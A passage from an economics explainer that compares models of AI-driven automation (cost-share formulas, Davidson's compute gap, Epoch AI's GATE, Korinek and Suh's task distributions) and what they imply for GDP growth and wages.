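Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Infinite productivity in every task that software now does would raise GDP by about 2 percent with σ at 0.5, and by less than 1 percent with σ at 0.3. They also apply it to cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume half of that pays for cognitive tasks. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in this third of the economy multiplies GDP by 1.5^(3/7), a gain of about 19 percent, which they give as 18.

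Jones has since published a version with a larger share. According to Conversable Economist, whose author is managing editor of the journal that published it, this version puts cognitive labour at 50 percent of the economy's inputs, and replacing all of it would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor attributes to Jones's model. With σ at 0.5, the same change would double GDP. The 19 percent figure therefore mostly reflects the choice of elasticity, rather than a finding about AI.

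For small improvements, economists use a simpler rule called Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the cost share by the proportional fall in cost. Korinek and colleagues illustrate it with a scenario for 2030. Labour earns 60 percent of income, AI affects 30 percent of labour tasks, firms use it in 40 percent of the cases where they could, and it cuts the cost of each by about 36 percent. The rule gives a productivity gain of 3.2 percent, close to the exact 2.9. (It works with the logarithm of the fall in cost, which here is 0.45.)

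The rule fails for very large improvements because the cost share shrinks as the tasks get cheaper. If the tasks that software does became a hundred times cheaper, the rule would give a gain of about 9 percent, and if they became ten thousand times cheaper, about 18 percent. With σ at 0.5, the true gain could not exceed 4.1 percent, even if every programmer and computer could move to other work.

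### Why today's cost shares understate the gain

The cost-share formula assumes that nothing else changes, including people's jobs. In the cognitive-work example, that means workers whose wages make up a third of GDP stop contributing to output. Suppose instead that they move to the physical and interpersonal tasks that people still do. If the two groups of workers earn the same wage, labour on those tasks doubles. With σ at 0.3 and the capital in all other tasks unchanged, GDP rises by 48 percent instead of 19. With σ at 0.5, it rises by 100 percent instead of 50.

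The faster an economy automates, the less of this extra gain it can get. If careers last about 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire each year, so an economy that automates 2 percent of its remaining tasks a year can shift much of its labor through retirement and new hiring. At 12.5 percent a year, people have to switch occupations in mid-career. Korinek and colleagues model how hard this is, since a software engineer, for example, may struggle to become an electrician. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages end up 11.5 percent lower in cognitive occupations than they would have been without AI, and 34 percent higher in all other occupations. GDP is still 32 percent higher. A fast-automating economy would therefore fall between the two ceilings, and *GATE*'s default assumption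 that labor moves freely is most optimistic in the scenarios where growth is fastest.

The formula also holds the list of automated tasks fixed, which matters because the gain rises faster than the automated share. If robots follow cognitive AI and take over the remaining third of GDP that goes to labour, the total gain rises from 19 percent to 60 percent when σ is 0.3. Automating the second third of the economy therefore adds more than twice as much as automating the first. A calculation that stops at software or cognitive work leaves out the gains from whatever those technologies help to automate next.

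Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that automation should spread to more tasks because firms will have strong incentives to improve the bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas raises productivity across all tasks, so nobody can aim research at the ones holding output back. Weak links strengthen Coey's argument, because as the remaining tasks take up a growing share of spending, automating one of them becomes more profitable. But a task may still be in the tail because well-funded attempts to automate it have failed.

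Some weak links also aren't human tasks, so automating every human task would leave them in place. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. Bayesian Investor, who expects far faster growth than Jones does, thinks the main constraints after 2030 will be things like energy.

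## How do compute-based models place easy and hard tasks, and why do they predict fast growth?

The growth limits above take the automation rate, x, as given. Compute-based models derive it from estimates of how much effective compute developers need before AI can do the easy tasks and the hard ones, and how quickly they add compute. The approach goes back to Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

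### Two marks and a gap

Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" again means profitably, and within a year of an organisation making it a priority. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so even plumbing includes some cognitive tasks. AI that can perform a task automates it only if there are also enough chips to run the copies needed to replace the people doing it.

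He calls the 20 percent mark fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy. Workers earn about half of the world's $100 trillion annual GDP, so AI that could do 20 percent of their work could add roughly $10 trillion a year.

Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training an AI to reach the 20 percent mark would take 10³² FLOP and training one to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶. His best guess for the FLOP gap is therefore four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible.

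Comparisons between brains suggest a narrow gap. Among people, a brain 10 percent bigger is associated with about five extra IQ points. If that relationship held up to a brain ten times bigger, the difference would be about 120 points, which Davidson thinks would be enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times bigger might need a hundred times the training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. Practical obstacles to automating part of a job also narrow the gap. If firms struggle to hand over some of a job and reorganise the rest, an AI that could *readily* do a fifth of all tasks would have to be nearly as capable as one that could do everything.

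Past AI progress suggests a wider gap. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might take AI from the 20 percent mark to full automation. The gap would be even wider if developers could train AI for the easy tasks on ten-second exercises but needed month-long ones for the hardest. The brain comparisons also don't account for how uneven AI's abilities are, since a system much weaker than a person overall might still take over many tasks that suit it.

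### The curve between the marks

Davidson interpolates to get a full distribution of task difficulty. The model's code sets the effective compute for 50 percent automation below the level for full automation by four sevenths of the gap between 20 percent and full automation. It sets the levels for 10 and 5 percent below the 20 percent level, also by fixed fractions of that gap, and connects all these points with straight lines on a log scale.

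With a gap of four orders of magnitude, a tenfold increase in effective compute automates about 9 percent of tasks at the bottom of the curve, 17 or 18 percent between the 20 and 50 percent marks, and 22 percent above the 50 percent mark. Tasks are therefore most densely packed at the hard end of the distribution, with no thin upper tail.

One objection is that this rule links early and late tasks for no good reason. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought, but leaves the 20 percent mark unchanged. The gap between the two widens to seven orders of magnitude, and all the other distances stretch with it. The compute needed for 5 percent automation then falls by a factor of about 12, even though the forecaster changed only the estimate for the hardest tasks. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential at 6 percent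 automation, which now happens about two and a half years sooner in the simulation. When the link is removed from the code, going from 20 to 100 percent automation takes 11 years instead of 8.6.

Davidson concludes that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a wider gap brings full automation *sooner*, because in his model limited but useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up the remaining automation. But whatever makes the last tasks hard in reality, such as a shortage of data, might also discourage investors or leave research more dependent on people, in which case a wide gap would go with late automation.

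### How automation speeds up AI research

At first, Davidson expects effective compute to grow about fivefold a year. At that pace, four orders of magnitude take log 10,000 / log 5, or 5.7 years. At a hundredfold a year they would take 2. His own estimates cover a similar range:

| Method | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple calculation | 8 |
| Human investment only, full model | 12 |
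| Full model with AI helping, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Full model with AI helping, median of 10,000 simulations | 3 |

The simple calculation gives more than 5.7 years because the fivefold pace can't last. That pace depends on developers using a growing fraction of the world's AI chips for the largest training run. Once that fraction stops growing, the pace falls to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. A tenth of the simulations take less than 0.8 years, and another tenth take more than 12.5.

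For the hardest tasks, the important difference is between 12 years and 5. In the full model, AI does a growing share of the work in chip design and AI research, and raises GDP, which pays for bigger training runs. If AI does a share f of research tasks and researchers move to the others, research speeds up by a factor of at least 1/(1 − f), and with unlimited AI labour by up to the cube of that factor. Research is two to eight times faster when AI does half of the tasks, and at least ten times faster when it does 90 percent. Because the speedup grows as AI does more of the research, the frontier is moving fastest when it reaches the hardest tasks.

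A simplified calculation shows the size of this effect. Suppose the frontier moves half an order of magnitude a year without AI's help, and 1/(1 − f) times as fast with it. If difficulty is log-uniform over a gap of four orders of magnitude, going from 20 to 100 percent takes 3.2 years instead of 8, and the last tenth of tasks takes 18 days instead of a year. The feedback has an even larger effect under the Pareto distribution from the earlier comparison. Without it, people still do 1 percent of tasks after 35 years. With it, the frontier speeds up exactly as fast as the remaining share shrinks, so machines take over 12.5 percentage points every year and finish in 6.4 years.

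That can't literally happen, because AI's capability would have to become infinite. The calculation also ignores that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Still, the result means that anyone who expects a fat tail to delay automation for decades must also expect this feedback to be weak.

A shortage of equipment may well limit how much AI can speed up its own development. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI labour without any extra equipment would speed up hardware research by about a hundredfold at most, and software researchers need chips for their experiments. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the forecasters now expect AI to speed up research less before automation is complete.

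### GATE's straight line

Epoch AI kept Davidson's gap in *GATE* but replaced the curve with a single straight line on the log scale. Let C be the effective compute of the largest training run, including any boost from extra inference. Below a threshold C₀, AI can do only a fixed initial share of tasks, f₀. Above an end point T, it can do all of them. In between,

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀).

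By default, f₀ is 10 percent and T is 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude below T. A "gap fraction" of 0.55 places the threshold for new automation 55 percent of that distance below T. This is about 6 orders of magnitude, so new automation begins near 10³⁰·⁵. From there, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks automated.

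An AI that can do a task may still need a lot of computing to do it. In *GATE*, a "digital worker" is enough computing to do as much of a task as one person does. The easiest task takes 10¹⁵ FLOP a year per digital worker, a figure based on early software for reading printed characters. The hardest takes 10²⁴, somewhat more than an estimate for the human brain. The 10²⁸ FLOP a year available for running AI at the start of 2025 would therefore have supported ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task, but only 10,000 on the hardest.

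Extra inference compute can make up for a training run that is too small, but by default only for tasks that require a run up to about 300 times larger than the largest so far. Automating these tasks becomes possible before it becomes affordable.

Epoch AI says its evidence for the gap is weak. It started from studies forecasting that AI would automate a substantial amount of work within a decade. Effective compute was on course to grow by five orders of magnitude in that time, so Epoch AI put the threshold five orders of magnitude above the largest existing run. The threshold is therefore a forecast date converted into FLOP. The end point T comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who based her estimates on the human brain and evolution. Users of *GATE* can set T anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

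Changing the gap fraction within its permitted range moves the start of automation by more than four orders of magnitude:

| Gap fraction | Size of gap (orders of magnitude) | Automation begins near | Share automated per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.3 | 10³² | 21 points |
| 0.55 (default) | 5.9 | 10³⁰·⁵ | 15 points |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 10²⁸ | 10 points |

A wider gap doesn't postpone full automation in this model, because T stays where it is. Automation starts earlier and proceeds more gradually.

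### Where AI stood at the end of 2026

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), although data on models since 2024 are scarce. If the trend has continued from Epoch AI's starting figure, the largest training run in late 2026 used about 10²⁷ FLOP. Including software progress at *GATE*'s initial rate raises that to 3 or 4 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP.

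The default threshold is about a thousand times higher. Even with the maximum boost from extra inference, such a model would fall short by a factor of three or four. So on the default settings, AI at the end of 2026 can do no tasks beyond those computers could already do at the start of 2025.

That is hard to reconcile with the rapid growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which Tadepalli uses to measure capability. But software makes up only about 2 percent of US GDP, so AI could take over much of the work of writing software without raising the economy-wide share by more than a point or two. The sharpness of the corner in the curve is probably a bigger mistake than its position, and Davidson's version avoids it by rising gradually from zero.

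The threshold may also be too high because Cotra's estimate and *GATE* measure compute in different units. Cotra's estimate assumed the algorithms of 2020, whereas effective compute in *GATE* is relative to those of 2025, and Epoch AI describes no adjustment for the difference. Epoch AI cites a rate of software progress for language models of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, five years of progress would lower T by two orders of magnitude. With the gap fraction still at 0.55, the threshold would drop to about 5 × 10²⁹. A late-2026 model could reach that with extra inference, and new automation would already have begun.

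### Fast growth with complementary tasks

*GATE* shows the world economy growing at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent a year during automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent, their bar for "explosive" growth, when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. Their model produces this growth even though its tasks are complements, with a substitution parameter of −0.65 (an elasticity σ of 0.61).

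The straight line explains much of the predicted fast growth. At 30 percent automation, another tenfold increase in effective compute automates 15 of the remaining 70 percentage points. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the automation rate x is about 22 percent. If workers can move between tasks, the combined output of all labour tasks can grow by up to x/(1 − σ), or 55 percent a year. Those tasks have a weight of 0.65 in total output, so GDP could grow by 36 percent a year even without new factories or offices. The remaining tasks limit output at every stage, but AI soon automates them too. At 90 percent automation, the same progress in AI gives an x of about 150 percent.

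Investment makes the frontier move faster. In *GATE*, a single planner, rather than competing firms, decides how much the world invests to maximise people's long-run consumption. By default, the planner knows the whole curve, including where it ends. The world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year, so automating every task would be extremely valuable. According to Potlogea and Ho, the planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, was for $500 billion. Most of the planner's spending comes before AI produces much of value. A planner who expected a long tail of hard-to-automate tasks would have less reason to invest early, so the assumed end point raises growth well before AI reaches it.

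AI labour can also accumulate in a way that human labour can't. Once AI can do every task, doubling the stock of chips and other capital doubles output, and reinvesting the proceeds can keep growth going without more people. Erdil and Besiroglu work out how cheap digital workers would have to be. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if building one costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate that computing hardware equivalent to one human brain costs about $15,000, in which case investing 20 percent of output is enough. Many countries already invest that much. If the brain does ten times more computing than they assume, explosive growth looks unlikely until hardware gets cheaper.

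These results don't include Davidson's research feedback. The planner in *GATE* can pay for research into chips and algorithms, but AI doesn't do any of it, and technology outside AI doesn't improve. Both omissions lower the model's predicted growth.

### Adding obstacles

In the default results, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that "far too aggressive to be plausible" and describe three obstacles that users can switch on.

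One stops workers from changing tasks, which lowers the 36 percent in the example above to 22 percent. Another makes research look less rewarding than it is, because AI developers capture only part of the benefit. On its own, this barely changes how much the planner invests in 2025.

The last obstacle is uncertainty about whether full automation is possible. The planner considers several possible curves that are identical at first but level off at different heights, and learns which is right only when AI passes the point where they separate. In one run, Potlogea and Ho have the planner assume a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks. This uncertainty and the weaker rewards for research together cut initial AI investment from 24 to 15 percent of world output.

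When AI can do 40 percent of tasks, growth reaches 12 percent even with all three obstacles at once, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak. Near full automation, growth still becomes explosive.

That last result offers only limited reassurance, because the true curve always reaches 100 percent. The planner worries about a limit that Epoch AI has already ruled out, and stops worrying once AI passes 30 percent. The simulations don't include a world in which AI really does stall at 30 percent, or needs ten times more compute for every further percentage point. They therefore show that temporary doubts about the hardest tasks don't prevent fast growth, but they don't test how the tasks themselves would affect growth if they were that hard to automate.

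Epoch AI doesn't present these results as its forecasts. In its guide to the model, it says they depend on the model's assumptions, are most useful for their qualitative patterns, and may in some cases be errors produced by the optimisation software. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why the planner invests so much more than real investors do. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it could equally be evidence that investors don't believe in the straight line.

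### Outside reviews

Epoch AI published a review by an outside economist who admired the model but doubted that one fixed number could describe how people and AI complement each other. For example, AI that now handles routine work for experienced professionals might later supervise or replace them. The reviewer thought that many of the model's qualitative results might not hold if the substitution parameter changed over time or varied across the economy. The reviewer also questioned the fixed list of tasks, since automation may create new work, such as taking part in medical trials of AI-developed drugs.

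The reviewer also questioned the claim that bigger models need less computing to do a hard task, given that they usually cost the most to run per word. *GATE*'s cost curve for hard tasks depends on this trade-off.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, by contrast, thought the model was too conservative. As far as he could tell, its assumptions were "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance", whether in speed or quality. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He and the economist could both be right, because his criticism concerns what happens once AI overtakes people and the economist's concerns the years before.

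*GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs above a threshold somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP. By default, the model lets software improve 10,000-fold at most. Even with that improvement and the largest boost from inference, automating the final task would take a training run of about 10³⁰ raw FLOP. The model doesn't include a limit from data movement, and one near the bottom of the range could stop automation partway.

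### Newer models

Later modellers have mostly applied the approach to AI research alone, where the feedback is strongest. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) converts effective compute directly into the share of AI research and development that machines do. The predicted date depends most on how steeply that share rises with effective compute and how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Nearly three years after Davidson's report, modellers still had no good measurement of how steep the rise in automation is, and METR names the link between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as a key uncertainty, along with the measurement of algorithmic progress.

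Tadepalli uses task length instead of effective compute, which helps to separate improvements that let AI do new tasks from those that let it do the same tasks with less computing. In a model that counts both as effective compute, either kind expands the set of tasks AI can do, even though making a chatbot cheaper to run doesn't by itself let it do new tasks. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation of *GATE*.

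### Erdil and Besiroglu on wide gaps and fat tails

Erdil and Besiroglu consider whether hard tasks could prevent explosive growth, and find this objection more compelling than most. If full automation multiplied world output by 10,000, but the gains arrived evenly over 80 years, growth would average only 12 percent a year. They suggest general-purpose robotics might take that long, since physical work may need far more computing, data and research than office work.

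They still think it unlikely, partly because spending is rising and chips and algorithms are improving. AI would take at most 30 to 40 years to cross even a gap of ten orders of magnitude, the largest they consider plausible. The same 10,000-fold gain would mean average growth of 36 percent a year over 30 years or 26 percent over 40, on either side of their 30 percent threshold.

Growth would also speed up over time, so even a very slow transition would end in explosive growth. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of today's tasks every year until none are left. With σ at 0.5 and workers free to move, the growth limit is 2 divided by the number of years to go. The limit is therefore 4 percent a year with 50 years left, 20 percent with ten, and more than 30 percent in the last six or seven years.

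Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could be explosive without full automation. If people kept a tenth of all tasks and σ were 0.5, output could still rise a hundredfold, and growth would average more than 30 percent a year if that rise took less than about 17 years. They concede that it could take much longer. They also accept that people keeping a larger share of tasks could prevent explosive growth. If people kept a quarter of tasks and σ were a third, output could rise only eightfold. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

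Erdil and Besiroglu's replies are stronger against a wide distribution than against a fat-tailed one. The final burst of growth happens because machines keep taking over the same number of tasks each year until none are left. Under a Pareto distribution, that number shrinks, and growth speeds up only if AI progress does. The ten-order limit on the gap doesn't rule out a fat tail either, because they take it from studies such as Cotra's and Davidson's, which assume that some finite amount of compute is enough for every task.

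## What happens if human tasks have no maximum difficulty?

In two of Korinek and Suh's four scenarios, people always have harder tasks left to do. Korinek and Suh focus mainly on wages. In their model, an endless supply of hard tasks can keep human labour valuable forever, but only if automation is slow compared with the growth of the capital stock.

### Two views of human work

The model ranks atomistic tasks by the computing power a machine needs to execute them. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) describes two views of how complex such tasks can get. On the first view, there is no limit to the complexity of the problems the human brain can solve. Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have taken over simple tasks and workers have moved on to more complex ones, and that could continue indefinitely. On the second view, the brain is a computer that turns sensations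 into actions, thoughts and emotions. Biology limits how much it can compute, so the tasks it can do have a maximum complexity, which machines will eventually reach.

Korinek and Suh represent the first view with the Pareto distribution described earlier and the second with a bounded one,

Φ(i) = 1 − (1 − log i / log Iₘₐₓ)^β,

where i is a task's complexity and Iₘₐₓ is the highest complexity of any human task. They set β to 1, the log-uniform case. A fourth scenario mixes the two distributions.

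| Scenario | Distribution | Pace of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Pareto | 1% of the remaining tasks a year |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded | Complete after 20 years |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded | Complete after 5 years |
| Bout of automation | Mixture | A large share within a few years, then an endless tail |

The 20 and 5 years are the ends of a guess that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made in May 2023 about when AGI might arrive. They aren't based on any measurement of tasks. Later that year, Korinek gave each of the first three scenarios a probability of more than 10 percent.

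### When labour stops being scarce

In this model, a unit of capital and a unit of labour produce the same amount of any task that machines can do. People earn more than machines only because some tasks still require people, and there aren't many people to do them. With K units of capital and L of labour, labour is scarce as long as each human task gets less labour than each automated task gets capital:

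L/(1 − f) < K/f, or equivalently f < K/(K + L).

Beyond that point, some workers do automated tasks alongside the machines, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. In the earlier economy with ten units of capital and one of labour, that point comes when machines can do ten elevenths of tasks.

The elasticity of substitution σ doesn't appear in the condition. It affects how much workers gain from being scarce, but not when the scarcity ends. For the economy with ten units of capital, the model gives these wages, as multiples of the wage before any automation:

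| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share automated when wages peak | 70% | 82% |
| Wage at the peak | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| Share automated when labour stops being scarce | 91% | 91% |
| Wage at that point | 1 | 1 |

In a simulation with σ at 0.2, wages fall by 85 percent while the automated share rises by only nine percentage points. Korinek's lecture *The economics of transformative AI* uses this simulation to show that automation could benefit workers for a long time and then suddenly hurt them. Strong complementarity limits how much automation can raise output, but it also makes the fall in wages steeper. So even if weak links hold back growth, they may not protect wages.

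### The race between automation and capital

The threshold rises as the economy builds more machines. With twenty units of capital per unit of labour, labour stays scarce until machines can do 95 percent of tasks. So wages depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep the threshold above the share of tasks machines can do.

With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital can grow at 18 percent a year in the long run. Once machines can do nearly everything, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. Households reinvest 56 percent of that output, which is equal to 28 percent of the capital stock, and 10 of those 28 points go to replacing worn-out machines.

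In the Pareto economy, meanwhile, labour per human task grows at the automation rate x. If x is above 18 percent, labour per task eventually catches up with capital per task, and wages collapse. A second boundary lies at 18 × (1 − σ), or 9 percent when σ is 0.5:

| Automation rate | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 9% | 2x | 2x | Settles at a constant |
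| 9% to 18% | 18% | 2 × (18% − x) | Falls towards zero |
| Above 18% | 18% | Zero, after a collapse | Falls towards zero |

In the first row, machines are plentiful and the remaining human tasks limit growth, so output grows at the limit derived earlier, x/(1 − σ). In the other two rows, machines are the scarce input. The Pareto economy from the four futures, with its constant x of 12.5 percent, belongs in the middle row. Its growth limit would be 25 percent a year if machines were unlimited, but because they are scarce, output grows at 18 percent and wages at 11 percent, and labour's share of income halves about every ten years.

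One version of the paper states that labour's share rises towards one in the middle case, which appears to be a mistake. By Korinek and Suh's equations, wages in this case grow more slowly than output while the workforce stays constant, so labour's share has to fall. Their formula for slower automation supports this, since it gives labour 57 percent of income when x is 1 percent and nothing when x reaches 9 percent. The proof also rules out labour ending up with all income.

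In the abstract of the same version, Korinek and Suh write that wages may rise forever if the tail of complex tasks is thick enough. In the abstract on the National Bureau of Economic Research website, they write instead that this may happen if automation is slow enough. The second wording is better because the effect of a tail's thickness depends on how fast the frontier moves. For example, the tail could be so thick that each tenfold gain in capability automates only 21 percent of the remaining tasks. If capability then grows tenfold every two years, x is 11.5 percent and wages keep rising. If it grows tenfold every year, x is 23 percent and wages collapse, even though the tasks are the same and never run out.

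The boundaries at 9 and 18 percent depend on the parameters too. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 units of output a year instead of 0.5, capital could grow by at most 8 percent a year, and the boundaries would drop to 4 and 8 percent. Wages in the 12.5 percent economy would then collapse.

### Four simulations

All four simulations start with machines doing 61 percent of tasks, 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, and labour earning about two thirds of income. In the business-as-usual scenario, output grows by about 2 percent a year, in line with the growth limit, and wages and the returns to capital rise nearly in tandem.

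In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. In the 5-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. Machines take over almost 8 percentage points of tasks a year, and the starting capital stock keeps labour scarce only until 82 percent of tasks are automated, which takes 2.7 years. Investment has little time to raise that threshold. Afterwards, wages stay at a little over a third of their starting level, while the economy grows at 18 percent a year in the long run.

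Under the bounded distribution, x rises as full automation approaches. It passes 9 percent with 11 years left and 18 percent with between five and six years left. An economy headed for full automation can therefore have decades of rising wages first, if the maximum difficulty is far enough away. During that period, wages alone wouldn't show whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty.

The bout of automation starts much like the 5-year scenario, with a collapse in wages. But then the easy tasks run out, x drops to 1 percent, and capital catches up with automation. If people kept a tenth of all tasks, for example, labour would become scarce again once there were nine units of capital per unit of labour, roughly twice as many as at the start. In the simulation, labour becomes scarce again around year 9, and wages start to grow. The endless tail of tasks makes the collapse temporary in this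 scenario but doesn't prevent it. In the fifth year, workers couldn't tell from their wages whether the collapse would be temporary.

These simulations let capital move freely between tasks. Korinek and Suh also consider capital that suits only one task, as AI chips do to some extent. If a large group of tasks becomes automatable at once, people keep doing them until there are enough chips. Wages fall as the chips arrive. They recover once machines have replaced everyone in those tasks, because more chips then only make the remaining human work more valuable. A chip shortage would spread the fall in wages over a longer period.

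### Scarce resources and unequal skills

So far the economy can always build more machines. Korinek and Suh next add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, with a weight of 10 percent in production:

Y = A × (output of all tasks)^0.9 × M^0.1,

where A is productivity and M is the amount of the resource. Each extra machine now has less of the resource to work with, so the return on capital falls until households stop adding to it. Once the capital stock stops growing, so does the threshold K/(K + L), but machines go on taking over tasks. However thick the tail is, the automated share eventually passes the threshold. In the example that Korinek and Suh simulate, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25.

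Any positive weight on the resource leads to the same outcome, but the date depends on how scarce the resource is and how well other inputs can substitute for it. Korinek suggests energy or certain rare earths as the next bottleneck, but finds no candidate obvious. Because the result holds even if tasks have no maximum difficulty, it undermines the reassuring reading of an endless tail more than any argument about the brain does.

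Faster research works in the other direction. After a collapse in the version without a fixed resource, the wage equals A, so if machines also automate research and raise A, workers get richer even as their share of income shrinks. Korinek and Suh show that with σ at one, growth becomes explosive once

(automated share of research) / [(1 − f) × (1 − θ)] > 1,

where θ measures how existing knowledge affects further discovery. Suppose discoveries get harder so quickly that doubling A cuts the output of research to a quarter (θ = −2). If machines do half of research, growth then explodes once they do more than 83 percent of production. Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to limit this too in the end, but they don't combine the two extensions in one model.

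The main model also assumes that everyone can do every human task. Another extension instead gives each worker a maximum task complexity. Once the automation frontier passes that maximum, the worker earns only as much as a machine, while people who can still do harder tasks benefit from automation. With an endless tail, the incomes of a shrinking group at the top can rise without limit as nearly everyone else's wages collapse. But if even the most skilled person has a maximum, all workers eventually stop being scarce, however many harder tasks exist.

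### Jobs that society keeps for people

People might create a tail deliberately. Korinek gives priests, judges and lawmakers as examples of "nostalgic" jobs, which society may keep for humans even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh represent this choice with a second distribution, Ψ, for how capable AI must become before society lets it do a task. Ψ cannot exceed Φ, and if Ψ levels off below one, people keep some tasks forever.

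Some of these jobs may still be automated, only later. If AI judges turned out to be much fairer than human ones, leaving verdicts to people could become hard to defend. Robot priests might become so hard to tell from human ones that a ban on them would be difficult to enforce.

A government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible in the long run would hold x at 9 percent, where wages grow by 18 percent a year. In the 20-year scenario, it would not intervene until about year 14, when it would start slowing automation. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all of the output it could have produced.

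Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, dislikes the idea of giving up growth "so that incumbents can collect rents" and would rather use AI to make people capable of more complex tasks, which in the model means raising the workers' own maximum. But Nottingham also reports an objection from the economist Phil Trammell that firms have a reason to automate work as long as human wages are high. This applies to any endless tail, whether natural or chosen. Korinek and Suh fix the frontier's speed in advance, so high wages in their model never lead to extra research. If they did, x could climb past 9 and then 18 percent without any change in the distribution of tasks.

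### Does a finite brain imply a limit within reach?

The argument for a maximum difficulty starts from the fact that a brain performs a finite amount of computation. If a computer can reproduce what a brain does, a finite amount of computing is enough to execute any task that one person can do. The further claim that machines will reach this amount within decades is less certain, because a machine has to learn a skill before it can use it.

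Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to *acquire* an acceptable way of doing it. These steps include searching through possible methods and checking whether they work. A skill can take few steps to use but very many to find. Someone who knows the combination to a six-digit lock can open it with a few turns of the dial, but someone who doesn't may have to try a million combinations. Each extra digit makes the search ten times longer but adds only a moment to opening the lock once the combination is known.

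Experience since 2023 suggests that acquiring skills is a larger obstacle than executing them. Korinek wrote that year that many measures of the computational complexity of leading AI models were already close to those of the human brain. The same year, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the cost of hardware equivalent to a brain at $15,000. If execution were the main difficulty, machines should by now be able to do nearly all human work, but people still do most of it. Slow adoption explains part of the difference, but AI still fails at work that people do with no more computation.

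The compute needed to acquire human skills must also be finite, since evolution, childhood and training have produced all of them, but it could be enormous. If the frontier advanced by half an order of magnitude a year, it would need 16 years just to cross the range of end points that *GATE* allows for full automation. The finite brain is therefore a good reason to expect a maximum difficulty, but it doesn't help much in predicting when AI will reach it.

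Checking whether a method works may be harder than running it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats measurability, rather than skill, as the main determinant of which work machines take over. It predicts that pay for easily measured work will fall towards the cost of computing, while pay for work in unstructured or deeply uncertain situations will rise with the productivity of the whole economy. Workers could lose that premium suddenly if a new way of measuring results made their task automatable. If this is right, the tail of hard tasks has no fixed shape. A single invention could make a large block of supposedly hard tasks automatable, while years of growth in compute might not do so for any of them.

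The finite-brain argument covers only computation, so physical work raises a different problem. Korinek estimates that just 10 to 20 percent of the economy is purely cognitive. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adapts a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo so that some essential physical tasks need very large or even infinite amounts of compute. Labour's share of income then stays positive in the long run instead of falling to zero. Very large requirements are plausible, given Moravec's observation about how much of the brain vision uses. Infinite requirements are hard to take literally, because a plumber does physical work with a finite brain. They make more sense as a stand-in for obstacles that more computing can't remove, such as a law or a customer's preference for a human worker.

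### Is new work a recombination of old tasks?

Korinek and Suh's argument depends on the list of atomistic tasks staying fixed. If the economy kept inventing harder ones, automating every task up to today's maximum difficulty wouldn't end human work. They think new occupations only rearrange old mental functions, and they give the prompt engineer as an example.

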